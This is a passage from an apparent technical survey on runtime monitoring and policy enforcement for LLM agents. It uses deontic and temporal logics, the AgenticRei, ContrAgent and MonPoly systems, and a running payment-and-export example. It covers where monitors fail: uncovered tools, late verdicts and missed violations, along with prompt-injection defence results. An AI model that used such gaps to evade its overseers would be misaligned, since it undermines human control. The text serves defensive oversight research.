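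He therefore adds an operator for compensation, `⊗`. The formula `φ ⊗ ψ` is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some point and ψ holds then or later. It is shorthand for `G φ ∨ F (¬φ ∧ F ψ)`, so it makes formulas shorter but doesn't let the logic express anything new. He writes the whole Act as four formulas and tests them on a run where A and D hold at one position, B holds at the next, and C never holds.

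| Intended meaning | Formula | At the position of A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Without an order, A is forbidden, and B compensates for it | `¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)` | True, because B follows A |
| An order permits A | `C → F A` | True, because there is no order |
| If A is forbidden, so is D | `G ¬A → G ¬D` | True, because A happens and `G ¬A` is false |
| If A is permitted, so is D | `F A → F D` | True, because A and D both happen |

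The formulas are also true at all other positions, so the run passes even though the organisation collected medical information illegally. This happens because the illegal collection makes `F A` true, and the last formula treats `F A` as a permission. The second formula, `C → F A`, is false if an organisation obtains a court order but never uses it. The organisation then counts as non-compliant, although a permission cannot be violated.

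Governatori's conclusion is more careful than his title suggests. He granted that the example defeats one formalisation, not LTL itself, and that somebody could work out all the lawful runs and derive formulas from them. He thought this pointless because people would have to settle every legal question before writing the formulas. He also argued that `F` is the natural choice for permission if permission means the absence of a prohibition, and that LTL cannot express permission without `F`.

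He also conjectured that the paradox affects many deontic logics. If a logic counts an action as permitted whenever it occurs in at least one legal state, and a state with a compensated violation is still somewhat legal, then the logic also counts the violation as permitted.

### The reply, and what each side established

By 2016, other authors were citing Governatori's paper as a reason not to specify norms in temporal logic. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) responded in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* with three formulas for the same Act, the first of which is slightly simplified here.

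| Kind of run | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | `G (C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))` | At every position there is an order, or no collection of either kind |
| Weakly compliant | `F (¬C ∧ A) ∧ G ((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G (¬C → ¬D)` | Personal information is collected illegally at least once, destruction follows each time, and medical information is never collected without an order |
| Violating | `F (¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))` | At some point without an order, medical information is collected, or personal information is collected and never destroyed |

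Every possible run belongs to exactly one of these classes. Governatori's test run is violating because D happens while C is false. The formulas have no symbol for permission, so a court order is a condition under which A and D are not violations, much like an approval in R1. Alechina and colleagues attribute the paradox to translating "permitted" as "will eventually happen", which they say has a completely different meaning.

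They also note that destruction "eventually" is unrealistic and that a real statute would set a time limit. A monitor would need one too. B also leaves implicit the Act's requirement that the data be destroyed before anyone accesses it. They suggest `¬read U destroy` for this, which is false if someone reads the data first.

The reply shows that LTL can express the conditions for complying with this Act, which is all a monitor needs to sort runs correctly. Governatori's paper shows that one obvious translation of deontic words into temporal operators gives wrong verdicts, and he gave reasons to expect the same failure elsewhere. His complaint that people must do the legal reasoning beforehand still applies. For example, Section 3 of the Act mentions permission to collect personal information, and Alechina and colleagues could replace this with C only because a court order is the sole ground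 for such permission.

If the legislature added the consent of the person concerned as a second ground, someone would have to change C to "C or consent" in each formula, and a missed occurrence would produce wrong verdicts without warning. A language with explicit permissions would need one new rule, "if there is consent, A is permitted", and could derive the permission for D from it.

Governatori's complaint seems less serious for agents than he suggested. He expected the check to be uninformative because the formulas would come from the same runs they were later used to check. But an operator writes R1 once, and the monitor applies it to runs that nobody has judged in advance.

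The three-way classification also applies to payment B. A run is fully compliant if R1 holds, weakly compliant if R1 fails but the agent reports every offending payment within two hours, and violating otherwise. For payments, the example run is weakly compliant. But that label implies that the report makes up for the payment, which R3 doesn't state. Governatori acknowledges that some duties triggered by a violation don't legally compensate for it. Recording "R1 violated, R3 satisfied" is safer because it lets the auditor decide whether the report excuses the payment.

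Governatori also separates duties triggered by an act from duties triggered by a violation. If the Act required destruction whenever someone collected personal information, an organisation with a court order would have to destroy what it had lawfully collected. R3 has a similar ambiguity. As worded, it requires a report about an unapproved payment of 400 euros, although R1 allows that payment. If the operator meant R3 as a response to violations of R1, its formula also needs the condition `a > 1000`.

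### Violations that stay on record

The three formulas classify a whole run but don't list its individual violations. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, built a logic to list them, for social simulations in which simulated people react to each other's misconduct. It extends CTL*, a temporal logic in which the future branches into alternatives. Like Anderson's reduction, it marks violations, but its marker also records which agent violated which norm, what the agent did or failed to do, from when this counted as a violation, and when the violation happened.

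There are separate operators for "violated", "repaired" and "punished". Mellema and Dignum prove that once a violation is true, it remains true at every later point. For payment B, "R1 violated at 26:00" would become true at position 9 and "repaired at 27:15" at position 10, and both would still be true when the ticket closes. Under the definition of repair, repairs are counted against the violations not yet repaired, so a single report could not clear two unapproved payments.

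Because violations are statements in the language, one norm can refer to the violation of another. In Mellema and Dignum's example, a norm forbids littering in a plaza. Littering activates a second norm, which requires the litterer to pick up the rubbish before leaving or pay a fine. A third norm obliges bystanders to call out the litterer. Each can the litterer throws is a new violation and activates the second norm again. Earlier systems with a less specific violation marker could not handle such repetition. Mellema and Dignum mention one that failed on a recurring duty like paying rent.

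Their own obligation operator can't represent two simultaneous obligations under one norm with different deadlines, so a tenant doesn't owe June's rent until May's deadline has passed or May's rent is paid. This matters for R2 because an agent that exported record 7 at 03:00 and record 9 at 03:30 would have two notification duties at once. Treating each record's duty as a separate norm might get around this.

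No one has yet established how hard it is to check formulas in this logic, or whether the logic is decidable. The violation operators refer to a single past, which a log can supply, whereas the obligation operator refers to every possible future. A monitor could use the idea behind the violation operators without the obligation operator by storing one entry for each violation and adding the time of its repair.

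### Priorities and waivers in AgenticRei

Written policies can conflict when several authorities issue them. A company may forbid the export of any dataset while a project permits its members to export a particular one, and a subpoena may require an export that both the company and the project would forbid. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype that resolves such conflicts for AI agents. It uses Rei, an older policy language with permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. A dispensation releases an agent from an obligation, just as a permission can lift a prohibition.

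AgenticRei intercepts each tool call or message to another agent before it takes effect. An extractor turns it into a subject, an action and a resource, and discards any credential whose issuer the policy doesn't trust. A policy engine then looks up the rules and returns PERMIT, PROHIBIT or DEFAULT-DENY, along with any obligations attached to a permitted action. Missing rules, timeouts and internal errors lead to DEFAULT-DENY. The surrounding software either lets the call through or returns a message about the policy violation, and the LLM has no part in the decision.

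Class hierarchies shorten the rules. A ban on reading protected health information also covers genetic test results if the engine's domain model lists them as a subclass, and it covers any subclass added later.

In the software-installation policy, an agent may install software on a managed host, and the permission carries an obligation to notify the chief information security officer. When the engine permits an installation, AgenticRei adds the text of the obligation to the tool's result so the agent learns of it. An obligation manager registers the obligation with a deadline and triggers an escalation if the agent misses the deadline. R2 has the same structure, with an export in place of the installation.

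One rule in the data-export policy bans exporting regulated datasets, and another permits it for agents with a credential from the company's compliance authority. Both rules apply to an agent that holds the credential. A separate rule gives the permission priority over the ban, so that agent may export the datasets and others may not. Many policy engines resolve such conflicts by the order of the rules or by a fixed principle. In Cedar, which is already in production use, a prohibition always overrides a permission. An explicit priority lets an auditor see which rule prevailed and ask who was entitled to set the priority.

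For a fixed set of rules, a temporal formula can express the same outcome if the exception is written into the ban, as Governatori did with the court order. This is harder to maintain because each new exception means editing an existing formula. The verdict also no longer shows that two rules conflicted.

A payments policy combines all of these. An agent may not make high-value payments on its own, but a credential from the treasury authority overrides the ban. The approved payment then creates a duty to file a report with the US financial-crime authority, and a dispensation waives the report if the other party is legally exempt. In a temporal formula, a waiver becomes another way to end the duty. For R2:

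`G ∀r (export(r) → F{≤60 min} (notify(r) ∨ waive(r)))`

If the data officer had waived the notification about record 9 at 05:30, this formula would hold for record 9, but the original R2 would still be violated. To cover a standing waiver issued before the export, the formula would also need a past operator. It doesn't show whether a notification or a waiver ended the duty, which the auditor may want to know.

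Joshi and colleagues make little use of time, as comparing the payments policy with R1 shows. The published rule tests only whether the agent presents a credential from the right issuer, not whether this payment was approved, for this amount, within the last 24 hours. Unless the credential has those limits, the approval of payment A could also let payment B through.

AgenticRei judges one action at a time, and Joshi and colleagues contrast it with systems that check an agent's whole trajectory. Its knowledge base holds stable rules and no session state. AgenticRei could apply R4 only if another component tracked whether the ticket is open and included that information with each request. The published system has no temporal reasoning beyond deadlines, which barely appear in its rules. The 15-day limit for the financial report appears only in a comment for human readers, and the software-installation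 rule has no time limit.

R3 also has no direct counterpart. In the published examples, an obligation arises because the engine permitted an action, but the duty to report payment B arises because the agent did something forbidden. If AgenticRei blocked every forbidden call, there would be no violation to report. R3 matters when a forbidden call gets past the check, for instance through a tool that AgenticRei doesn't intercept.

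Joshi and colleagues measured speed on a single machine. Each decision took under 10 milliseconds from end to end. The query itself took less than one millisecond, and communication between programs took most of the rest. They call these measurements preliminary, and the timings don't measure whether the rules capture what a company meant.

The prototype only simulates credential verification, by matching the issuer's name without checking a cryptographic signature. Its integration with production agent software is unfinished. The prototype guarantees that an obligation is registered, but the agent still has to perform it, and Joshi and colleagues do not settle what evidence should count as performance. The audit record identifies the matched rule and the policy version but contains only the names of attributes, not their values, so an auditor could see that the engine had considered an amount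 but not what the amount was.

### Penalties for breaking policy

AgenticRei is designed to make violations impossible, at least for the calls it intercepts. Tummala and Inclezan instead let an agent plan to break a rule but penalize it for doing so. Earlier formal work on norms also included sanctions. For example, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, by Alechina, Dastani and Logan, an agent that violates a conditional norm incurs a sanction.

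Tummala and Inclezan extend AOPL with penalty points and translate it into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for consistent sets of conclusions. The solver adds points whenever the agent does something it isn't permitted to do, omits an action it is obliged to take, or takes one it is obliged to avoid. Each penalty is linked to a rule and a time step, so a plan's total can be broken down by violation.

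The main test uses a self-driving car on a small street map. Most violations carry a penalty of one to three points. In normal mode, the planner minimises penalties first and then travel time. In emergency mode, it minimises travel time first and then penalties. On one trip, the normal plan incurs no penalty and takes 67 time units, including a wait for a stopped school bus. The emergency plan takes 30 units and incurs 15 points for entering a closed street and speeding on every stretch of road.

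In emergency mode, the planner minimizes travel time first and uses penalty points only to choose between equally fast plans, so even a large penalty cannot rule out a faster plan. Tummala and Inclezan therefore assign 50 points to violations that could injure people and add a hard constraint that excludes every plan containing such a violation. With this constraint, the car stops for pedestrians even in an emergency, while the planner from earlier work that they use for comparison does not stop.

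The solver took about 3.6 to 5.5 seconds on most of the traffic problems, and up to 18.6 seconds when it had more speeds to choose from. The earlier planner took less than two seconds but chose worse speeds. These delays may be acceptable for planning a trip, but would be far too long for a check before every tool call.

If R1 were a rule of this type, an agent in emergency mode would pay without approval whenever that saved time. Approval would be optional, as in the merged formula for R1 and R3, except that the violation would stay on record with its points. Duties with deadlines also need care, because the solver adds points at every step where the agent hasn't yet performed a required action. A simple translation of R2 would therefore add points from the moment of the export, even if the agent sent its notification well within the hour. To avoid this, R2 would have to apply only once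 the deadline arrives.

Penalties can also help explain a planner's decisions. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, apply them to a program that schedules nurses. The penalty for understaffing a shift is five points plus the number of missing nurses, so having one nurse on a shift that needs three adds seven points. Splitting a nurse's weekly days off adds three. When someone asks why a nurse has a certain shift, the program works out what would have happened otherwise and lists the rules that the alternative would have broken.

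Such an explanation is accurate because the scheduler chooses by adding up penalties. An LLM agent doesn't choose its tool calls that way. An auditor could use the same penalty points to rank the violations in the agent's trace by severity, but they wouldn't explain why the agent made payment B.

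## How a monitor judges a run that has not ended

A monitor can check some rules from the events it has already read, but for others it has to wait for later events. R5 has both a past-time and a future-time formula, so it illustrates both cases. The simplest monitors work on formulas without data, in which `export` stands for the export of any record.

### Past-time rules

The past-time formula for R5 is `G ((¬close S export) → log)`. To check it at position 10, a naive monitor would search back through the log for an export with no closing event after it. In 2002, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu published an algorithm that makes the search unnecessary. It works because the value of a past-time formula depends only on the current event and on values the monitor computed at the previous position:

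- `O φ` is true now if φ is true now or `O φ` was true at the previous position.
- `φ S ψ` is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and `φ S ψ` was true at the previous position.
- `H φ` is true now if φ is true now and `H φ` was true at the previous position.

Before the first event, `O` and `S` formulas count as false and `H` formulas as true.

For R5 the monitor stores two bits. Bit s is the value of `¬close S export`, so it is 1 while the duty to keep logging is in force. Bit h is 1 as long as logging has never lapsed during such a period. At each event the monitor updates s first and then h:

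`s := export ∨ (¬close ∧ s)`

`h := h ∧ (¬s ∨ log)`

The last column shows what h would be if someone had switched logging off at position 9 only.

| Position | Event | s | h | h with logging off at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket opens | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Read record 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Approve payment A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Pay A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Export record 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Notify about record 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
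| 7 | Export record 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Notify about record 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Pay B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | Report payment B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | Ticket closes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | Read record 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Once h is 0 it can't return to 1, because each new value of h is a conjunction that includes the old value. R4 needs a similar bit for `¬close S open`, and that bit is 0 when the agent reads record 7 at position 12.

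The monitor goes through the formula once per event and stores about one bit per temporal operator. Neither the work per event nor the memory depends on the length of the trace, so R5 needs two bits whether the trace has twelve events or twelve million. Rules about particular payments or records need more memory, because the monitor has to store sets of values instead of single bits.

The construction is mechanical enough that Cohen and Peled (2024) had an LLM carry it out in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*. Their prompts have the model translate a plain-language rule into a past-time formula and then turn the formula into a monitor. Some of the prompts also have the model check its own output.

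The recursion also assumes that every event has one previous event. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, Bollig (2026) argues that this is wrong for agents working in parallel. Suppose one agent closes a ticket while another is about to read a customer record. A central log may list the closing first, even though the second agent has not yet been informed of it. Bollig's logic therefore evaluates "previous" and "since" over the events causally visible to the agent making the decision.

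### Automata and rewriting

When the agent exports record 9 at 05:00, the monitor cannot determine from its stored bits whether `F notify` is true. It can only track what the agent still has to do. It can do this with an automaton, a finite set of states with a rule for moving between them at each event. Two states are enough for `G (export → F notify)`. An export moves the automaton to "notification owed", a notification moves it back to "nothing owed", and any other event leaves the state unchanged.

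A program can translate any LTLf formula into an automaton before the run starts, but the result may be very large. If the formula has n subformulas, the rest of the trace may have to satisfy any of up to 2^n combinations of them. Several combinations may be acceptable at once, since `φ ∨ ψ` can become true in two ways. An automaton with a single current state must therefore track a set of combinations, and there are up to 2^(2^n) such sets, or about four billion for n = 5. This doubly exponential size is a worst case, and many ordinary rules need only a few states.

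Past-time formulas avoid this problem. The two bits for R5 also describe an automaton with at most four states, but the monitor computes the next state directly, without listing all the states.

For future-time formulas, a monitor can instead rewrite the formula after each event so that it states what the rest of the run must satisfy. For plain statements φ and ψ, `F φ` becomes `true` if φ holds now and otherwise stays as it is. `φ W ψ` becomes `true` if ψ holds now, stays as it is if only φ holds, and becomes `false` if neither holds.

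R5's future-time formula, `G (export → (log W close))`, stays the same for the first four events. After the export at position 5, the monitor has to satisfy this instead:

`(log W close) ∧ G (export → (log W close))`

The export at position 7 adds a second copy of `log W close`. The monitor has to merge it with the first, or the formula would grow with every export. When the ticket closes at position 11, `log W close` becomes `true` and the original formula remains. If logging had been off at position 9, both `log W close` and the whole formula would have become `false` there.

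Rewriting saves the monitor from building the full automaton, but the monitor can detect a violation late. For example, a policy might require a notification after every export and forbid notifications once the customer objects. If the customer objects while a notification is outstanding, the remaining formula contains `F notify ∧ G ¬notify`. No continuation can satisfy both parts, but neither part is false by itself. A monitor that only simplifies each part would not report the violation until the agent sent a notification or the run ended.

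Some systems use neither method. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which translates temporal rules into first-order logic and passes them to a solver while the LLM generates its next call. According to Xiao and colleagues, Agent-C solves a query over the trace at each call, whereas a monitor that uses bits or rewriting only updates what it has stored. Agent-C also needs control over the model's output tokens, which an operator who rents a model through a web service may not have.

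### Satisfied, violated or still open

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) defines three verdicts for a prefix. The monitor reports "satisfied" if the rule holds however the run continues, "violated" if it fails however the run continues, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The paper covers untimed and timed rules, and for LTL it shows how to generate the smallest possible deterministic monitor.

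R2 is open when the agent exports record 9 at 05:00. After 06:00, every continuation violates it, but a monitor that reads only events doesn't report the violation until the late notification arrives at 06:30. A clock event at 06:01 would let it report the violation 29 minutes earlier, but one at 06:00 would be too early because a notification with the same time stamp could still follow.

A half-hour delay may not matter much, but agents can be idle for much longer. The example agent does nothing between 06:30 and 26:00. If it had exported another record at 06:31 and notified nobody, the monitor would have detected the violation more than 18 hours after the deadline.

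The open verdict also covers different situations. R2 is open at 04:30, when the agent owes nothing, and at 05:30, when it owes a notification. In another paper, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split the open verdict into two, according to whether the rule would hold if the run stopped at that point. Xiao and colleagues use this four-valued version. On R2, the two scales compare as follows:

| After | Three verdicts | Four verdicts |
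|---|---|---|
| 02:00, payment A | Open | Currently satisfied |
| 03:00, export of record 7 | Open | Currently violated |
| 03:40, notification about record 7 | Open | Currently satisfied |
| 05:00, export of record 9 | Open | Currently violated |
| 06:30, notification about record 9 | Violated | Permanently violated |

For R2, "currently violated" means that a duty is pending. At 05:30 the agent has done nothing wrong. The verdict doesn't show which duties are pending or how many, so an agent with twenty outstanding notifications would get the same verdict as an agent with one.

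### Rules that never get a final verdict

Without its deadline, the rule becomes `G (export → F notify)`. Whatever has happened so far, the agent could still satisfy this rule by sending a notification and never exporting again, or violate it by exporting another record and never notifying anybody afterward. The verdict therefore stays inconclusive for as long as the run continues.

A rule is monitorable if every prefix can be extended to one that gives a final verdict. `G (export → F notify)` isn't monitorable, because no prefix gives a final verdict. `F notify` is monitorable, because a single notification satisfies it permanently. R2 and R5 are also monitorable, because the agent could violate either of them after any prefix.

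Monitorability only means that a final verdict remains possible. An agent that complies with R5 will never receive the verdict "satisfied" during the run, because it could always export another record and logging could then fail. For rules of the form "always", an auditor of a run in progress can therefore expect either "violated" or "no violation so far".

A monitor can reach a verdict earlier if it has extra knowledge about the system. Ferrando discusses predictive runtime verification, in which the monitor considers only the continuations that a model of the system allows. For example, if the operator has permanently withdrawn the agent's access to the notification tool, no possible continuation contains a notification, so the monitor can report a violation as soon as the agent exports a record. Ferrando suggests that an LLM could help infer such models from informal descriptions or suggest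 likely continuations, and that the monitor should return to the ordinary verdicts when the suggestions are unreliable. Ferrando reports no experiments on this proposal, and an LLM's guess would show the auditor that a violation is likely without proving it.

Another option is to check the agent's plan before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) does this for agents that write their whole plan as a short program before they call any tool. It turns the program into a finite-state model and checks every path through it, so it can test a rule such as "every incident ticket is eventually resolved or escalated". In one test, it rejected a plan that opened a ticket and left it for the day shift. The model leaves out the conditions on branches and loops, so CaMeLoT may reject a plan that would have been safe. Agents that pick each call after reading the last result, like the example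 agent, have no such plan to check.

### When the run counts as finished

Once somebody declares a run finished, every LTLf formula is either true or false. `G (export → F notify)` is then false if any export has had no notification, and true otherwise. The declaration can change a verdict even though the agent has done nothing new.

Declaring the example run finished at 05:30 would make R2 false, although the agent still had half an hour to notify the data officer about record 9. The end is usually obvious for a chatbot that answers one question and stops, but an agent that works for weeks may never reach an obvious end. Its operator has to choose one, such as the closing of a ticket or the end of a working day. A duty without a deadline can stay pending indefinitely if the operator never declares an end. Declaring one every night will make the monitor report violations for work that the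 agent would have finished in the morning.

Splitting a long run into sessions can also cause errors in monitoring past-time rules. Suppose the operator starts a new trace at 24:00 and resets all the stored bits. The monitor would lose the information that the agent had exported records, so it would not report a violation of R5 if logging failed at 26:00. It would also lose the information that the ticket was open, so it would report a permitted read at 27:00 as a violation of R4. The operator can prevent both errors by carrying the stored bits into the new session, which adds almost no overhead.

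A monitor can use the same formula for runs in progress and finished runs. For example, it can use Elkoussy and Perez's specifications to score a completed trace or to check each prefix before a call goes ahead. The two uses don't always give the same answer, but Xiao and colleagues worked out a condition under which they do.

### ContrAgent

Xiao and colleagues published a system called ContrAgent in September 2026. Two of its three creators, Xiao and Liu, work at Sponsio Labs, and the software began as a version of that company's open-source monitor. The results below are therefore partly the company's tests of its own technology.

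ContrAgent expresses each rule as an assume-guarantee contract, which pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee that the agent must keep as long as the assumption holds. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service sends invalid data, the refund that follows doesn't count as a breach by the agent.

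Both parts are LTLf formulas. Their basic statements are fixed tests on the run, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, an argument matches a pattern, or a count stays below a limit. The monitor evaluates these tests without an LLM. The assumption may refer only to things outside the agent's control, including tool results, user input, permissions and the actions of other agents.

Each formula compiles to an automaton in principle, but in practice ContrAgent rewrites the assumption and the guarantee after every event, so the work per event doesn't grow with the length of the trace. Counters remain outside the automaton because including every possible count would give it infinitely many states. Before a library of contracts is used, ContrAgent tests whether all of them can apply and be satisfied together. If they can't, it looks for the smallest groups that conflict.

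At any point in a run, a contract has one of three values:

| Value | While the run continues | When the run has ended |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption has failed permanently | The assumption is false |
| FAIL | The guarantee has failed permanently and the assumption has not | The assumption is true and the guarantee is false |
| ACTIVE | Neither has happened | Both are true |

A contract can be ACTIVE during a run while the agent still has duties to perform. For example, a contract that guarantees `G (export → F notify)` stays ACTIVE after an export for as long as the run lasts. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any pending duty, and the contract becomes FAIL if the agent still doesn't perform it.

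Xiao and colleagues prove that online and offline verdicts agree under two conditions: the assumption is true of the complete trace, and the guarantee is a safety property. The contract's final verdict is then FAIL exactly when its verdict was FAIL at some earlier prefix. This is because any complete trace that violates a safety property has a prefix that already violates it, and no continuation can undo that violation.

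Both conditions are necessary. `G (export → F notify)` isn't a safety property, and a run that exports but never notifies becomes FAIL only when it ends. For the other condition, suppose a contract assumes that the policy service will eventually respond. If the agent breaks its guarantee before the service has responded, the contract is FAIL, since the service may still respond. If the run then ends without a response, the assumption is false and the contract changes from FAIL to IDLE.

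The result concerns exact verdicts, but ContrAgent's rewriting can report a permanent violation later than the prefix where it occurs. The formal model also has no clock. ContrAgent can test how much time has passed since an event, but Xiao and colleagues call this an extension of the implementation, so the proof doesn't cover the 60 minutes in R2.

They tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks. The times are medians on a laptop.

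| Benchmark | Task | ContrAgent | Comparison | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Enforce written procedures during live runs | 90% success, 98% safety | LLM judge: 24% success, 98% safety | 0.097 ms per call |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Stop prompt injections in recorded runs | 11.1% of attacks succeed | LLM filter: 6.84%; no defence: 47.7% | 0.16 ms per call |
| R-Judge | Find unsafe behaviour in 571 records | F1 score of 91.8% | GPT-4o as judge: 74.4%; humans: about 89% | 0.040 ms per record |
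| τ²-bench | Check recorded customer service for broken procedures | See below | No LLM judge | 0.592 ms per call |

On SOPBench, success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it doesn't carry out. Without a guard, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 91 per cent success and 32 per cent safety. A second LLM that judged every call made the agent safe but blocked most of the permitted tasks. It added 1.34 seconds per task, while ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds. Putting the procedure into the agent's prompt gave 64 per cent success and 94 per cent safety, but with a weaker model safety fell to 45 per cent, while ContrAgent's remained at 98 per cent.

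ContrAgent did less well on recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. It wrongly flagged under 1 per cent of the safe runs for 19 of the models, but caught only about three quarters of the unsafe runs overall. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught 54.7 per cent of 95 unsafe runs, which is hard to reconcile with 98 per cent safety in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contract library doesn't cover. A monitor can miss violations of such rules even if it evaluates every formula correctly.

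On AgentDojo, the LLM filter let fewer attacks through than ContrAgent, and the agent completed 71.8 per cent of ordinary tasks with either defence. ContrAgent's advantage there is speed, since the filter took about 500 milliseconds per call. ContrAgent's contracts took each task's legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which an operator may not have. A version that learned from the recorded attacks cut the attack success rate to 0.79 per cent, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks.

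R-Judge contains 301 unsafe and 270 safe records. ContrAgent flagged 87.0 per cent of the unsafe records (its recall), and 97.0 per cent of the records it flagged were unsafe (its precision). AgentAuditor achieved a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by using an LLM judge with a memory of earlier cases. The records ContrAgent missed were unsafe because of what the text meant, which a check on tool calls can't detect.

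τ²-bench normally checks only whether the agent leaves the database in the right state. Xiao and colleagues added 37 procedural rules and applied them to 4,464 recorded runs. Depending on the domain, Claude 3.7 reached the correct state on all four attempts for 25 to 60 per cent of the tasks, but it never did so without breaking a procedural rule at least once. Most of this is due to one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks that Claude 3.7 completed correctly and by the rules on all four attempts was 59, 26 and 19 per cent in the three domains. Counting runs with any violation can therefore give a misleading picture if one rule is trivial, and an auditor needs the verdict for each rule.

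### Monitors for conversations and for teams of agents

TemporalGuard, which Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled presented in July 2026, applies past-time rules to conversations with an LLM. Nikolaou and colleagues describe it as enforcing temporal constraints on the conversation up to the current point. Such a rule could forbid the model from revealing account details unless the user has already identified themselves.

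The bits for such a rule are as easy to update as those for R5, but deciding whether a message counts as identification is much harder than reading a tool's name from a log. A mistake in that decision gives a wrong verdict even if the logic is correct. Past-time LTL also can't add up numbers, so it can't express "no more than 5,000 euros in refunds per conversation".

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) takes its notation from the languages that engineers use to test chip designs. Its software, Oroboro, checks short patterns of events, much as a search tool checks patterns of letters. In the test system, from a Google tutorial, a weather agent passes greetings and farewells to two other agents. One of the rules is:

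`xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather`

If control passes to the greeting agent, the next tool call must be to say hello, and the one after that must return control to the weather agent. The clock advances one step at each tool call, so Oroboro can reach a verdict within three calls. When a pattern fails, Oroboro reports the step and the part of the pattern where it failed, which makes the fault easier to find than a bare "violated" would.

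The published operators repeat a pattern only a fixed or limited number of times, and none means "eventually", so Oroboro doesn't have to leave a verdict open indefinitely while calls keep coming. A user could require a notification within the next five tool calls, but not at some unspecified later point. In ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, no rule failed. In ten more runs, with a small Llama model in the greeting and farewell agents, Oroboro found occasional violations. All the runs used the same two-line conversation, so they show that the checks can catch such mistakes but not how often agents make them.

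## Rules about particular objects, amounts and times

R1 requires approval of the particular payment that the agent makes, but a monitor that stores only bits can't distinguish one payment from another. A bit for `O approve` would become 1 at 00:30, when a human approves payment A, and would still be 1 at 26:00, when the agent pays B. With the 24-hour window added, the monitor would catch payment B, but only because the approval of A is 25 and a half hours old by then. If the agent had paid B at 20:00, the monitor would have accepted the approval of A as approval of B.

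The operator can't set up one bit per payment either, because nobody knows in advance which payments the agent will make. The monitor needs a table that grows as approvals arrive.

### R1 as a computation on tables

MonPoly works with such tables. Its algorithm dates from 2008, and Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring Metric First-Order Temporal Properties*, give the full account. MonPoly looks for violations, so it drops "always" and "for every" from R1 and negates the rest:

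`pay(p, a) ∧ a > 1000 ∧ ¬O{≤24 h} approve(p, a)`

Any payment p and amount a that make this formula true at an event violate R1 there. To find them, MonPoly computes a table for each part of the formula, listing the values that make that part true. It can discard most tables after each event, but it has to keep the one for `O`. The 2023 retrospective by Basin and colleagues lists the steps for a rule of the same form. For R1, they are:

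1. List the approvals in the current event.
2. Delete stored approvals that are more than 24 hours old, and add the new ones with their time. A repeated approval replaces the earlier one.
3. Read off the payments and amounts in the stored table, which are the values that make `O{≤24 h} approve(p, a)` true.
4. List the payments in the current event that exceed 1,000 euros.
5. Remove each payment that also appears, with the same amount, in the stored table. Any payment that remains violates R1.

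On the example run, this gives:

| Position | Time | Stored approvals | Payments above 1,000 euros | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 00:00–00:10 | Empty | None | None |
| 3 | 00:30 | (A, 1800) from 00:30 | None | None |
| 4 | 02:00 | (A, 1800) from 00:30 | (A, 1800) | None |
| 5–8 | 03:00–06:30 | (A, 1800) from 00:30 | None | None |
| 9 | 26:00 | Empty | (B, 2400) | (B, 2400) |
| 10–12 | 27:15–28:05 | Empty | None | None |

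Payment B violates R1 at position 9. It would also have violated R1 at 20:00, because the row (A, 1800) doesn't match (B, 2400).

MonPoly reports the values along with the violation. If time stamps count seconds from the start of the run, its report for payment B would be `@93600. (time-point 8): (B,2400)`. MonPoly numbers events from zero, so its time-point 8 is position 9 in the table.

The stored row for A remains after the agent has paid A, so R1 would also accept a second payment of 1,800 euros under the same name at 03:00. If each approval should cover only one payment, the condition has to be:

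`O{≤24 h} approve(p, a) ∧ Y (¬pay(p, a) S approve(p, a))`

The added part requires that the agent had not used the approval before the current event. Without `Y`, the current payment would count as a use of its own approval.

### Which formulas MonPoly accepts

Every table has to be finite. The formula `¬O{≤24 h} approve(p, a)` is true for every payment that nobody has approved, including all the payments that nobody has ever proposed, so its table would be infinite. R1 avoids this problem because the monitor only has to test the payments in the current event. MonPoly checks for such problems before it starts, using conditions on the form of the formula. The retrospective lists them along with the table operations, and these are the main ones:

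| Form | Condition | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| `φ ∧ ψ` | None | Join: combine the rows that agree on shared variables |
| `φ ∧ ¬ψ` | φ contains every variable of ψ | Remove the rows of φ that match a row of ψ |
| `φ ∨ ψ` | Both have the same variables | Merge the tables |
| `∃x φ` | None | Delete the column for x |
| `φ S ψ` or `¬φ S ψ` | ψ contains every variable of φ | Update a stored table |
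| `φ U ψ` or `¬φ U ψ` | ψ contains every variable of φ, and the window is finite | Wait for later events |

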